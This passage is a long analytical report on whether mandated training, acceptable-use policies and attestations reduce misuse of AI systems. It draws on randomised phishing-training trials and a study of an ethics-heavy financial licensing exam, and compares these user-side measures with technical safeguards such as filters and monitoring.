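# How much user training and acceptable-use policies reduce AI misuse

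## What user-side safeguards are and how their effect is measured

A user-side safeguard is a measure that reduces misuse of a system by changing what its users choose to do. Organisations that give staff, customers or researchers access to AI systems rely on several. Mandated training is instruction that people must complete to keep a job, a licence or access to a system. An acceptable-use policy is a set of written rules on what people may do with a system, which users must accept to get access. An attestation is a signed statement by a user or an organisation that certain facts are true or that the signer will follow certain rules. None of these alters the system, so a user who has completed the training and signed the form can still type any request they could type before.

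Acceptable-use policies are standard among AI developers. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Developers make the rules binding by putting them in their terms of service or in the model's copyright licence, and they reserve the right to limit a user's queries or ban the account. Klyman distinguishes these rules from model behaviour policies, which govern what the model will do.

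*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines misuse safeguards as technical interventions by developers, so a user's signed promise would not count. "Misuse" is often defined narrowly too. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) limits misuse risks to harm that a deployer or user causes intentionally, which excludes an employee leaking a file by mistake. An organisation deciding who gets access needs broader definitions of both "safeguard" and "misuse", because it will have to deal with such mistakes as well.

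### An insurer switches off a filter

Suppose an insurance company has 500 claims handlers who summarise police reports and medical files. The company's AI system keeps blocking text about assaults and suicides because its filters treat descriptions of violence and self-harm as risky. The company asks its supplier for a less restricted version.

According to Microsoft's *Limited access*, any customer of its cloud platform can adjust how severe a passage must be before the filter acts, but only approved customers can turn the guardrails partly or fully off. Customers must apply separately to change abuse monitoring. When a guardrail is off, the platform stops looking for the kind of content it covers, according to Microsoft's *Guardrails overview*. The customer must still follow Microsoft's terms and code of conduct.

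The insurer gets its approval and adds a one-hour course, a two-page policy and a form in which each handler promises to use the system only for claims work. Those are its user-side safeguards. The technical ones available to it or its supplier look quite different:

- Refusals: the developer trains the model to decline certain requests, for instance by fine-tuning it on examples of refusals, a method that Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes.
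- Filters: a separate program checks each request or answer and can stop it. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of such controls, lists Anthropic's classifiers, which run on the company's own servers.
- Monitoring: software searches the record of use for signs of abuse.
- Account limits: the administrator restricts who can log in, how many requests they can make and which files the system can open.

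Providers' documentation often mixes enforceable controls with advice. OpenAI's safety best-practice guidance recommends human review and checks on customers' identity, but *Beyond Training* classes it as advisory because the platform does not enforce it. A trusted access programme gives vetted users AI capabilities that ordinary accounts do not get. It combines a technical control with a check on the person, much as *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes.

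A similar distinction has long existed in workplace safety. The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US institute for occupational safety, ranks engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation above administrative controls such as training, because training requires continuing effort from workers and supervisors. A guard on a saw protects a tired operator as well as an alert one. The parallel is imperfect because people do find wordings that get past AI filters, while saw operators are not looking for a way around the guard. Even so, a promise to follow an acceptable-use policy depends entirely on the user's goodwill, and a filter does not.

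Monitoring can be both a technical and a user-side safeguard. The software that searches the insurer's logs is technical, and it can catch a breach whether or not anyone knows it exists. Once the company tells its handlers about the search, they may also choose to act differently, and that part of the effect is user-side.

### Careless, knowing and malicious misuse

Misuse can be careless, knowing or malicious. Careless misuse is a breach by someone who did not know, understand or remember the rule, such as a handler at the insurer who pastes a claimant's full medical file into the system, unaware that the policy forbids it. Knowing misuse is a breach by someone who knows the rule but breaks it for convenience or gain, without meaning serious harm. For example, a handler with forty claims due by Friday sends the system's draft refusal letters unread, despite knowing that a person must read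 each one first. Malicious misuse is misuse by anyone who sought access to the system, or uses it, in order to cause harm, such as a handler who uses the unfiltered system to write threats to a former partner.

Security agencies sort people in a similar way, though one label can mislead. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, distinguishes accidental, negligent and intentional insiders, and classes negligence as "unintentional". Yet CISA describes negligent insiders as people who generally know the policies and choose to ignore them. They mean to break the rules but not to cause damage, so they are knowing misusers in the terms above. CISA's revised guide separates malice, negligence and unintentional acts and adds material on AI, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026).

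The act alone often does not show which kind it was. In a 2025 case at CISA, the agency's parent department had blocked ChatGPT for most employees, but the acting director had an exception and reportedly uploaded contracting documents. The files were marked "for official use only", and the uploads set off automated warnings, according to TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT*. In a statement quoted in MeriTalk's *CISA Confirms Acting Director Used ChatGPT Under Short Term Exception*, the agency described the use as permitted, limited and subject to departmental controls. Senator Grassley (2026) then asked in a letter, among other things, whether the acting director had received any guidance on the scope of that use. If nobody explained the limits, better instructions might have helped. If the limits were clear, more instruction would have added little,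 and if the uploads fell within the permission, the permission itself was at fault.

This is why one measure can work on careless users and fail on malicious ones. A course gives the handler with the medical file information he or she lacked, but the handler writing threats already knew that the insurer disapproves of them. Having to sign a policy is no obstacle to someone who is already prepared to lie. *Malicious Insider Threats*, an overview for managers, suggests training and better procedures for honest mistakes but better worker engagement for negligence, and treats malicious insiders as a separate problem. Willison and Warkentin complain in *Beyond deterrence* that research has concentrated on people who break security rules through poor training, low motivation or oversight, and has paid less attention to intentional abuse.

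The insurer's filter would probably have stopped the threats. When the company turned it off and added a training course, it replaced a measure that affects every user with one that mainly affects well-meaning users.

### From a rule to a decision

A rule can fail even when users mean well. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* treats training and policies as messages that a person must process before any behaviour changes, and identifies where that processing can fail. The main points of failure for the insurer's rule about medical files are the following.

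1. The rule has to reach the handler. A new employee may have joined after the email went out.
2. The handler has to read it, which is more than scrolling to the "accept" button.
3. The handler has to understand it. Does "medical file" include a letter from a family doctor?
4. Months later, with a claim open on the screen, the handler has to remember the rule and recognise that this is a case for it. Cranor treats recognition as a skill of its own: people who can spot a phishing email that resembles the training examples may miss one that does not.
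5. The reasons to comply have to outweigh the reasons to break the rule, such as the forty claims due by Friday.

Cranor adds that people must be able to comply. Many users break password rules because they cannot memorise random strings, however motivated they are.

An invented example shows how quickly the losses add up. Suppose a rule against pasting in medical files reaches 95% of the handlers who would otherwise do it, 60% of those read it, 90% of the readers understand it, 60% of those remember it at the right moment, and 80% of those decide to comply. The rule then prevents about 25% of the breaches, which is the product of the five rates. Perfectly clear wording would raise that only to 27%, whereas getting 90% of those it reaches to read the rule would raise it to 37%. Cranor warns that the stages are not strictly linear and that people skip or repeat some of them, so the product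 is useful only for finding the weak point.

Careless misuse comes from a failure at one of the first four steps. Knowing and malicious misusers have passed all four, and the rule fails to stop them at the fifth. Cranor designed the framework for people who do not intend to attack the system, and recommends ordinary computer security tools for those who do.

### Deterrence

An organisation can also try to change the fifth step by threatening a penalty. *A Tale of Two Deterrents* (Willison, Lowry and Paternoster, 2018) defines deterrence as using the threat of sanctions to inhibit conduct. The sanction may be formal, such as dismissal, or informal, such as the contempt of colleagues. Deterrence depends on how likely, severe and quick the would-be offender thinks the punishment will be, weighed against the benefit of the offence.

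In the simplest version of this calculation, a person breaks a rule when B is greater than p × S, where B is the benefit of breaking it, p is the perceived chance of punishment and S is the size of the penalty. Suppose skipping the review of a letter is worth $30 to a handler who believes that the company catches one such breach in a thousand and that the penalty is a lost bonus of $5,000. The expected penalty is $5, so the handler skips the review. If the company convinces the handler that it catches one in a hundred, the expected penalty rises to $50 and the handler does the review.

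*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US National Institute of Justice, reports that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of punishment, partly because offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. The criminologist Nagin, in *Deterrence*, attributes the effect more narrowly to the certainty of apprehension. The research company NSI, in a 2024 review, ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity, and cautions that deterrent effects are usually weak. Most of this evidence concerns crime and policing, so it applies only roughly to office software. It does suggest that a policy threatening dismissal will achieve little if staff believe that nobody looks at the logs.

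Training and deterrence are easy to confuse because one course can contain both. A course might teach employees how to handle medical files and also explain how the company audits sessions, which raises the perceived chance of being caught. Willison and colleagues found that a large group of studies of workplace computing had not measured sanctions and had used training, awareness programmes or policies as stand-ins. Such studies cannot show whether people behaved better because they learned something or because they feared punishment.

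### Measuring the effect

Suppose 14% of the insurer's handlers broke the policy last year and 8% of those who took the new course broke it this year. Part of that fall of 6 percentage points may have come from the handlers' extra year of practice with the system, or from any update the supplier made to it. Researchers can separate the course's effect from these other causes by using a control group, meaning people in the study who do not receive the measure. If 10% of the untrained handlers broke the policy this year, then the rate would have fallen by 4 points without the course, and the course accounts for the other 2.

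Comparing trained and untrained users is fair only if the two groups were alike to begin with. Users who volunteer for a course are probably more careful than those who avoid it. Randomly assigning people to the course or to a control group removes that difference on average. The analyst then has to compare everyone assigned to each group, including people who never finished the course, because counting only those who finished would again select for more careful users.

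The same result can sound large or small depending on whether it is given in percentage points, which are the difference between two percentages, or as a relative change. A fall from 10% to 8% is a fall of 2 percentage points, or a relative fall of 20%. Among 500 people, it means 40 rule-breakers instead of 50. A fall from 1% to 0.8% is also a relative fall of 20%, but it means 4 rule-breakers instead of 5. Someone deciding on access needs to know the starting rate and how many rule-breakers remain, particularly where a single breach could do serious damage.

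The difference could also be due to chance. With 250 handlers in each group, 10% against 8% is 25 people against 20, and a standard 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about 3 points worse to 7 points better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 2-point effect at the usual significance threshold, the insurer would need roughly 3,200 people in each group. Small organisations can rarely test their own courses this way, so they have to rely on evidence from larger ones.

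Most organisations instead have only the numbers the course itself generates. A completion rate of 98% shows that nearly all staff at least clicked to the end. A quiz score shows what they understood ten minutes later, often after several attempts, but not whether they will remember it months later or care about it when they are busy. Surveys that ask staff what they intend to do come closer to measuring behaviour, but they don't observe it. Academic research has the same weakness. Willison and colleagues reviewed studies of deterrence in workplace computing and found that virtually all used surveys or hypothetical scenarios. They found only one field experiment with a control group.

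An organisation can count only the breaches it detects, so the recorded number is the actual number multiplied by the detection rate, the share of breaches it finds. Say the insurer's handlers commit 100 breaches in the first year and the company detects 20% of them, recording 20. It then introduces the course and, in the same month, buys better software for searching the logs. In the second year the handlers commit 80 breaches and the company detects half, recording 40. Actual breaches have fallen by a fifth, but recorded breaches have doubled, and a manager who reads only the records may cancel the course. The opposite error is at least as likely. If handlers move their forbidden work to their own phones, recorded breaches fall even though the handlers' behaviour hasn't changed.

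Random assignment also helps when monitoring misses some breaches, provided that the company monitors both groups in the same way and the course does not teach people to hide their breaches. The relative difference between the groups then stays the same, but the difference in percentage points shrinks. For example, if monitoring detects 20% of breaches and each person commits at most one, true rates of 10% and 8% are recorded as 2% and 1.6%. A better design avoids this problem by giving everyone the same test and recording what each person does.

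## Phishing training at a hospital system with 19,500 employees

In phishing, an attacker sends an email that appears to come from someone trustworthy to get the recipient to click a harmful link, open a harmful file or type in a password. Many employers test their staff with simulated phishing, in which they send harmless imitations of these emails and record who clicks. In embedded training, anyone who clicks lands on a web page that explains the mistake and lists the warning signs.

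These exercises avoid the problem of undetected breaches, because the employer knows who received each email and the software logs every click. They mainly measure careless misuse. Someone who clicks on a fake message about holiday allowance has usually failed to notice a trick, much as the insurer's claims handler pastes in a medical file without thinking of the policy. But nobody is trying to trick the claims handler, so training might work better against careless use of an AI system than against phishing.

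### The trial at UC San Diego Health

UC San Diego Health, a university medical centre, ran its simulated phishing as a randomised trial between January and October 2023. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian et al., 2025) reports the results. The trial covered 19,789 active full-time employees, from doctors and nurses to finance and IT staff. Each received one fake email in each of eight months, and anyone who clicked its link failed that month's test.

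The centre randomly assigned every employee to one of five groups of roughly 3,950 people and kept them there throughout. The groups differed only in what appeared after a click:

- Control: an error page of the kind that browsers show when a page is missing, with no mention of phishing.
- Generic static: a fixed page of tips from the training supplier Proofpoint.
- Generic interactive: an example of a phishing email, with questions that the employee had to answer.
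- Contextual static: the page of tips, rewritten around the email the employee had just clicked, with its warning signs in red.
- Contextual interactive: the questions, rewritten around that same email.

The emails used ten lures, such as a suspended Outlook account, a shared document, a parking violation or a new dress code. The order of the lures varied, but each lure went to people in all five groups at the same time. An unusually convincing email therefore raised the failure rate of trained and untrained employees alike and could not be mistaken for an effect of the training. The groups were also large enough to detect a difference that the insurer, with its 500 handlers, would probably have missed.

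Trained employees did fail less often. The table compares the failure rates that Ho and colleagues report for the control group with the average of the four trained groups' rates.

| Lure | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical file on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
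| Docusign request | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The unweighted mean of the ten control rates is about 13.8%, so this is a relative fall of roughly 12%, and almost nine in ten of the failures expected without training still happened. Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusts for the lure, the month, the order of the emails and each person's earlier failures. In that model, the odds of failing were 9.5% lower in the trained groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to about 14%, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance.

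In its announcement, *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, UC San Diego rounded the effect to 2%, which is a difference in percentage points, not a relative reduction.

The content of the phishing email affected click rates far more than training did. Across all five groups, 1.8% of recipients clicked on the message about their Outlook password and 30.8% on the one about vacation policy. A real attacker can choose the more effective email, and at the rates in the table, about 310 of 1,000 untrained employees and 308 of 1,000 trained ones would click on the vacation message.

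The share of employees who had failed at least one test also grew over time. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked. After eight months 56% had clicked at least once and 26% at least twice, and one person had failed every test. Hundreds of people avoided the first seven emails and then fell for the eighth. Passing one test was a weak sign that a person would pass the next, which is a problem for any organisation that screens users with a single test before giving them access.

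The 1.7-point difference probably understates the lesson's effect on the people who saw it. The comparison includes everyone in each group, but only those who clicked got a lesson, around 10% of recipients in a typical month. The figure therefore measures the effect of running the whole programme, which is what an employer has to decide about. Some people in the control group may also have guessed from the error page that they had clicked on something bad, which would narrow the gap a little. The researchers counted only clicks, so they do not know how many employees would have gone on to type in a password.

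### Most employees closed the page

The training software timed each session. Over half ended within 10 seconds, and more than three-quarters lasted less than a minute. Depending on the training format, 37% to 51% of sessions had a recorded time of zero seconds, although browser settings that block the timer may account for some of those. Employees completed just under 24% of sessions, meaning they reached the end and clicked a button to acknowledge the lesson.

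Ho and colleagues think that employees treat security as secondary to their work. Boredom with repeated lessons does not seem to explain the low completion rate, since people completed 23% of their first sessions and 24% of later ones. In Cranor's framework, the lesson mostly failed at the second step, reading, so its quality made little difference to people who didn't read it.

Among employees assigned to interactive lessons, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who had completed none. The lessons may not have caused the difference, because employees chose whether to finish them, and those who did may be more careful with email.

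Ho and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation, because employees who completed a static page did no better than those who closed it. If the only difference were that careful people are more likely to finish, finishers should have done better in both formats. The argument has some force, but an interactive lesson requires an answer to every question, while a static page requires only one click at the bottom. In the generic formats, employees completed 33% of static sessions but only 16% of interactive ones, so those who finished interactive lessons may well have been more conscientious. The researchers leave the question open. Settling it would take a trial in which some randomly chosen employees have to finish the lesson.

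Each additional static lesson a person completed was associated with about 18% higher odds of failure. Only people who keep failing can complete several lessons, so the association may reflect who those people are more than any effect of the lessons, even though the researchers adjusted for earlier failures.

### The yearly course

All full-time staff at the centre also had to take an online security course once a year. The course, from another supplier, KnowBe4, used videos and quizzes and focused heavily on phishing. This is the most familiar form of mandated training. The US health department recommends such a course to medium and large healthcare organisations, along with monthly phishing simulations.

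Because everybody had to take the course, there was no untrained group to compare with. Ho and colleagues instead compared employees by how long ago they had taken it, which varied because they had joined at different times of year. On any given day, some had finished the course the week before and others eleven months before, and about 16% were overdue. If the course taught people to avoid phishing and they gradually forgot, those who had taken it recently should have failed less often, but they did not. The odds of failing fell by 0.2% for every 30 days since the course, a difference that chance could easily produce.

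This correlational result on time since training is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison. It is evidence against a large benefit that wears off within the year. A benefit that lasted for years would not show up in these data, because employees trained recently and those trained long ago would share it equally. Employees who let the course lapse may also differ from those who take it on time in ways that affect how they handle email.

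Earlier research suggests that the benefits of training wear off quickly. In the studies that Ho and colleagues review, people scored better on security quizzes right after a course but lost the gain within a few months, in one case within a month. Other research finds that people retain phishing lessons for between a few days and a few months. At those rates, annual training would give an employer some protection for only a fraction of the year at best.

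### When the lesson backfires, and when a reminder is enough

The largest experiment of this kind before the San Diego trial had a worse result for training. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months, 14,733 randomly selected employees each received eight fake emails. Only half of them were shown a training page if they fell for one.

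The half with training clicked 3,593 times (about 6.1% of the emails) and the half without it 3,087 times (about 5.2%). Mistakes more serious than clicking, such as submitting a password, were about 27% more common in the trained half (2,730 compared with 2,155).

Some employees seem to have misread the training page, which may explain why the lesson made people worse at avoiding phishing. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 participants and got 151 complete answers. Of those who remembered the page, 43% agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% that the company was protecting them from bad emails. An employee who thinks the page means the IT department has stopped an attack has little reason to be careful next time. The numbers are small and the explanation is tentative. It also concerns a page that people could close at once, and the trial did not test compulsory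 lessons.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, then tested which part of embedded training is effective. Their trial covered 4,554 employees of a Swiss company, who each received three fake emails over six weeks. Some saw a training page immediately after typing in their login details. Others got no lesson but received an email the next morning warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group got neither, and nobody told them they had failed.

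Training helped this time. Of the 127 people in the control group who fell for at least one email, about ten fell for all three. Only one of the 151 who fell for at least one email and saw only the training page fell for all three. But the morning email worked about as well as the page, with two of 136 people falling for all three. The first such email contained no advice on how to spot phishing, so Lain and colleagues conclude that employees benefit from the reminder and get little from the lesson.

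That conclusion goes slightly further than the trial supports, because no group received a plain reminder. The email also went to the employee's manager and threatened extra work, so it could have acted as a deterrent by showing employees that the company sees their clicks and that a penalty would follow. The trial does show that a message with almost no teaching in it can match a lesson, whether it works by reminding employees or by increasing their fear of the consequences of another mistake.

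Interviews with 25 participants suggest that inattention was the main weakness. Almost none of those who had seen the training page had read it. Some had no time, and others lost interest once they realised that the email was a test. The few who did read it said they already knew the advice. They described working through a mass of emails and clicking without thinking. One interviewee was sure that both emails were malicious but opened them anyway, which is closer to knowing misuse than to carelessness.

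The company also tried three refinements. Sending the lesson the next morning, when people might have more time, worked as well as sending it immediately. Promising a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a fake email changed nothing. Employees who had failed twice had to take the training, and their manager checked that they did, but they did no better afterwards than comparable people in the control group. That last comparison included only a few dozen employees, so it could easily have missed a useful effect.

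The two trials' results on whether embedded training helps may differ because the emails were spaced differently. The second trial sent employees a new test every few weeks, soon enough for them to remember failing the last one. The first sent eight emails over 15 months. If training mainly makes people more alert for a few weeks, the second design would detect that benefit and the first would mostly miss it. The San Diego trial, which sent monthly emails and found a small benefit, fits between the two, but three trials with different staff and lures are too few to establish a pattern.

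Two further experiments found little benefit from training. Ho and colleagues describe an earlier randomised study by Caputo and others, which found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff over three rounds of emails. In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) compared an untrained control group at a US financial technology firm of 12,511 employees with colleagues who had attended a lecture and others who had also done interactive exercises. They tested the groups with emails of graded difficulty and found the training ineffective.

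### People who click again and again

Employers often give extra lessons to staff who repeatedly fail phishing tests. Whether this makes sense depends on why they fail. Some people may be prone to clicking no matter what happens to them, because of their job or habits. Or clicking on a fake email and landing on a friendly web page may itself make the next click more likely.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 192,840 fake phishing emails sent to 19,341 staff at a large research university in 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for people who had not. Most of that gap seems to come from stable differences between people. After adjusting for those differences, Hydari and colleagues estimate that clicking and seeing the page that followed raised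 the chance of clicking on the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

The study cannot show that the lesson does harm, because it had no group that clicked and got no lesson. Everyone who clicked saw a page of some kind, and the estimate compares them with people who did not click. Without a page, the people who clicked might have done even worse.

The more useful finding concerns the design of the page, which differed from one campaign to another:

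- After a page with none of the features that the researchers looked for, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by about 6.2 points.
- Where the page addressed the emotions or mental shortcuts that the email had exploited, the rise was about 1.3 points.
- Where it did this and also urged people to report suspicious emails, the rise was 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.
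- A copy of the phishing email with its warning signs marked made matters slightly worse.

The best pages removed the added risk that followed a click, but they did not reduce people's existing tendency to click. The university also did not assign the designs at random. It used the emotional framing only after emails that played on curiosity, and the tendency to click again was weaker after those emails anyway. The result justifies a randomised test of page designs, which would cost an employer very little, but it is weak evidence that rewriting a page will solve the problem.

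Two other patterns in the university's records are discouraging. First, employees did not seem to learn to spot the tricks that had just caught them. An earlier click raised the chance of falling for the next email by about 4 percentage points if that email used none of the same persuasive tricks, and by 11 points if it used exactly the same ones. Second, employees who spent 20 seconds or more on the page were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within 10 seconds. Hydari and colleagues suspect that people learn from a pleasant page with no consequences that clicking is safe, which would match the questionnaire answers in Lain and colleagues' first trial.

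### The evidence in favour of training

Many studies do find that training works. *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021), a survey of the field, lists many experiments, most of them small, and the successes outnumber the failures. In one experiment with 320 participants, training people to look closely at links improved their performance. In another, with 40 participants, a game helped but standard training materials did not. In a third, with 101 participants, a short video had no effect.

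Laboratory conditions partly explain the good results. Volunteers have come to take part in a study, and Ho and colleagues cite one in which participants spent 15 minutes on the training. Hospital employees had other things to do and usually spent only a few seconds on it. The laboratory studies suggest that people can learn to recognise phishing if they pay attention to the training, but they give little evidence of how many employees will.

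Another reason is that studies often measure what people know rather than what they do. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of all kinds of security training. Training improved knowledge and attitudes by 1.02 standard deviations (a unit based on how much people normally differ from one another), which is a large effect. For behaviour, the estimate was 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.80. That interval includes both no benefit and a large one, so it doesn't support Prümmer and colleagues' conclusion that training clearly failed to change behaviour. The comparison does confirm that quiz scores are a poor guide to behaviour.

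The design of the training may matter too. Koning and Bullee describe a 2020 meta-analysis by Bullee and Junger of 19 studies with 23,146 participants, which found a medium-sized benefit on average. About a third of the measures had no effect or a negative one, and the effects declined slightly over time. Demanding formats such as games worked better than reading a text. That fits the better results of people who completed interactive lessons in San Diego, and it is the best argument that common forms of training fail because they require too little effort.

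In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies with the same owner throughout 2024. Staff took a course when they joined and every year afterward, and received about one fake phishing email a month. Anyone who failed had to complete a short lesson before returning to normal work. They report that the failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, and that people who failed and took the lesson were 70% less likely to fail again.

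The study had no untrained control group. The companies divided their staff into 30 random groups only to vary the emails and make it harder for colleagues to warn one another, and everyone got the same training. The fall from 8.5% to 4.2% may therefore reflect the training, easier emails, or staff who had come to expect a test every month. The emails did vary in difficulty, as 36% of recipients fell for one and nobody fell for two others.

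The 70% figure is even harder to interpret. It is roughly the share of people who failed once and did not fail again, and there is no untrained group to compare it with. Suppose someone has a constant 5% chance of falling for any email, about the average in this study, and has seven emails left after a first failure. Even if the lesson taught them nothing, they would have a 70% chance (0.95^7) of not failing again. Similarly, in the first trial by Lain and colleagues, 76% of the people who made a serious mistake made only one, although half of the participants had no training page.

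The programme may still have worked. Compulsory lessons may well be better than pages that people can close. The study also found that during hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of the successful attacks, so something in the programme, or at least experience of the company, may protect people. The companies could have tested whether the follow-up lesson helped by withholding it from ten of their 30 existing random groups for a year.

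Training may also have benefits that click rates do not measure. In a doctoral dissertation, Chen found that people who had taken part in group discussions or role-playing about phishing reported more of the test emails than a control group did. One employee's report can protect the rest. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of the reports of a fake email arrived within five minutes of its delivery, so a company could often block a real attack before most of its staff opened the message. The San Diego trial did not measure reporting.

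### What reduced the risk more

The 15-month trial also tested a warning banner at the top of the email. In groups of equal size, employees clicked 3,964 times with no banner, 1,427 times with a short one and 1,289 times with a detailed one. Warning employees before they clicked thus cut clicks by about two-thirds, while a page of advice shown after a mistake had made things worse at the same company.

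A banner is still a user-side safeguard, because the employee can ignore it, but it depends on software to recognise a suspicious email. It also avoids most of the ways a rule can fail, since employees don't have to read it in advance or remember it. The trial probably overstated how well the banner works, because only the fake emails carried it and employees could learn that any email with a banner was fake. A real filter would also flag some harmless messages and miss some dangerous ones, so people would trust the banner less.

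Ho and colleagues advise organisations with limited budgets to prioritise technical measures over training. They single out hardware security keys as a second proof of identity at login, and password managers that fill in a password only on the website it belongs to. Such a password manager leaves the phishing page's login box empty even if an employee has clicked on the fake vacation policy and believes it.

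## Ethics exams for financial advisers and codes of conduct in companies

Misconduct by financial advisers is a better test than phishing of whether training can change what people do when they already know it is wrong. An adviser who forges a customer's signature knows not to, while most people who fail a phishing test have made a mistake. The most useful evidence comes from a change to an American licensing exam.

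### A licensing exam with less ethics in it

Financial representatives in the US must pass a set of exams before they can sell investment advice. One exam, the Series 66, has a technical section on subjects such as capital market theory and a section on rules and ethics. The rules cover record-keeping, how advisers may charge and when they may take possession of a client's money, according to *Study finds ethics can be taught* (Sutherland, 2020). The ethics questions cover fiduciary duty, the obligation to act in the investor's interest rather than one's own.

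Until the end of 2009, rules and ethics made up 80% of the Series 66 exam. On January 1, 2010, the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which designs the exam, cut their share to 50% and increased the share of technical material by the same amount. The new version had 100 questions, according to NASAA's *Uniform Combined State Law Examination (Series 66) Exam Specifications and Outline* (2011), so the 30-point cut equaled 30 questions.

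In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) treated the change as a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control that puts similar people into different groups, somewhat as random assignment would.

1. They collected records on nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers who worked at US securities firms between 2007 and 2017.
2. They separated the advisers who had passed the older exam from those who had passed the newer one.
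3. They compared advisers who had the same employer in the same place and year. A branch manager may push staff to sell unsuitable products, and a market crash brings complaints everywhere, but both kinds of adviser in that branch feel the effect.
4. They adjusted for differences in qualifications and experience, as MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), a press release about the study, explains.

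The researchers measured misconduct largely through BrokerCheck, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority's public database. They counted customer complaints, arbitration cases, regulatory actions, dismissals, bankruptcies, and civil and criminal proceedings, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Can ethics be taught?*, a summary from the University of Texas. Sutherland reports that about 8% of people in the industry had misconduct on their records, ranging from failing to explain a risk to theft.

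Like the insurer's logs, the database contains only what somebody noticed. A client who does not realise that an adviser has overcharged them will not complain. Comparing colleagues in the same branch reduces this problem, because they have the same supervisors and probably similar clients. The comparison would not help if studying more rules mainly made advisers better at staying out of the database, for instance by keeping paperwork that defeats a complaint.

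Advisers who had passed the older exam, which covered more rules and ethics, were about one-fourth less likely to commit misconduct in any given year. If 100 of every 10,000 advisers who had passed the newer exam committed recorded misconduct in a year, the figure for the older exam would be 75, a difference of a quarter of a percentage point. The relative reduction is about twice that from phishing training in San Diego.

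Both groups had to pass an exam with at least half its content on rules and ethics. The study therefore measures the effect of having more ethics content rather than less. It is unknown how either group would have behaved without an exam.

### Knowing the rules or caring about them

Kowaleski and colleagues tested whether advisers who took the newer exam committed more misconduct simply because they knew fewer rules. They looked separately at 18,754 incidents of theft, fraud and deceit, which advisers would recognise as wrong without an exam. Advisers who took the older exam committed fewer of these too. The researchers conclude that the exam changed what advisers saw as acceptable conduct, as well as what they knew.

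This is the best evidence so far that instruction can reduce deliberate wrongdoing, but it does not establish how. Candidates also learn what regulators look for and what an adviser can lose, which may deter them. In the MIT Sloan release, Sutherland says ethics training may both make advisers value their reputation more and make misconduct psychologically harder for them.

The extra ethics content affected the least experienced advisers most. It had little or no effect on advisers with several years in the industry or on those who already had misconduct on their records. The average candidate had worked in the industry for about five years before passing, so newcomers probably account for much more than their share of the overall effect. Past offenders are far more likely than other advisers to commit misconduct, so the extra content had the least effect on the advisers who posed the greatest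 risk.

The exam also had less effect at firms where misconduct was common. MIT Sloan attributes this to contagion, with advisers picking up the habits of the people around them. The subgroup results are less certain than the main one because each is based on fewer people, and newcomers differ from veterans in many ways besides openness to instruction. But the results all fit the idea that the exam shapes people who have not yet formed habits.

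Some advisers reacted to a bad employer by leaving. After news broke in 2016 that Wells Fargo had opened millions of fake accounts to meet sales targets, its advisers who had taken the older exam were the most likely to leave. *Can ethics be taught?*, an article by Walsh for MIT Sloan, reports that across the industry these advisers were 6.5% more likely than others to leave firms that later had a major scandal. Such departures are good for the advisers' own records, but they leave the firm with fewer people who object to misconduct.

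### Other explanations for the gap

Nobody assigned candidates to an exam at random, so some other difference between the groups could have caused the gap. Candidates knew the change was coming. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *Series 63, Series 65 and Series 66 Changed* reported that a course provider had promised new study material in late November for people taking one of the exams in January. Candidates who planned ahead could have taken the familiar version in December, and people who plan ahead may also be more careful with clients' money. However, only those who qualified near the end of 2009 could have done this, not someone who passed in 2007.

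The difficulty of the exam may have changed too. The pass mark for a related exam, the Series 65, rose from 68.5% to 72% on the same day, according to RIA Compliance Consultants' *Recent Changes Regarding the Series 65 and Series 66 Examinations* (2010). If the Series 66 also became harder to pass, it would probably have kept out more weak candidates and made the newer advisers look better. They looked worse, so a higher pass mark is an unlikely explanation unless technically stronger candidates tend to be less honest.

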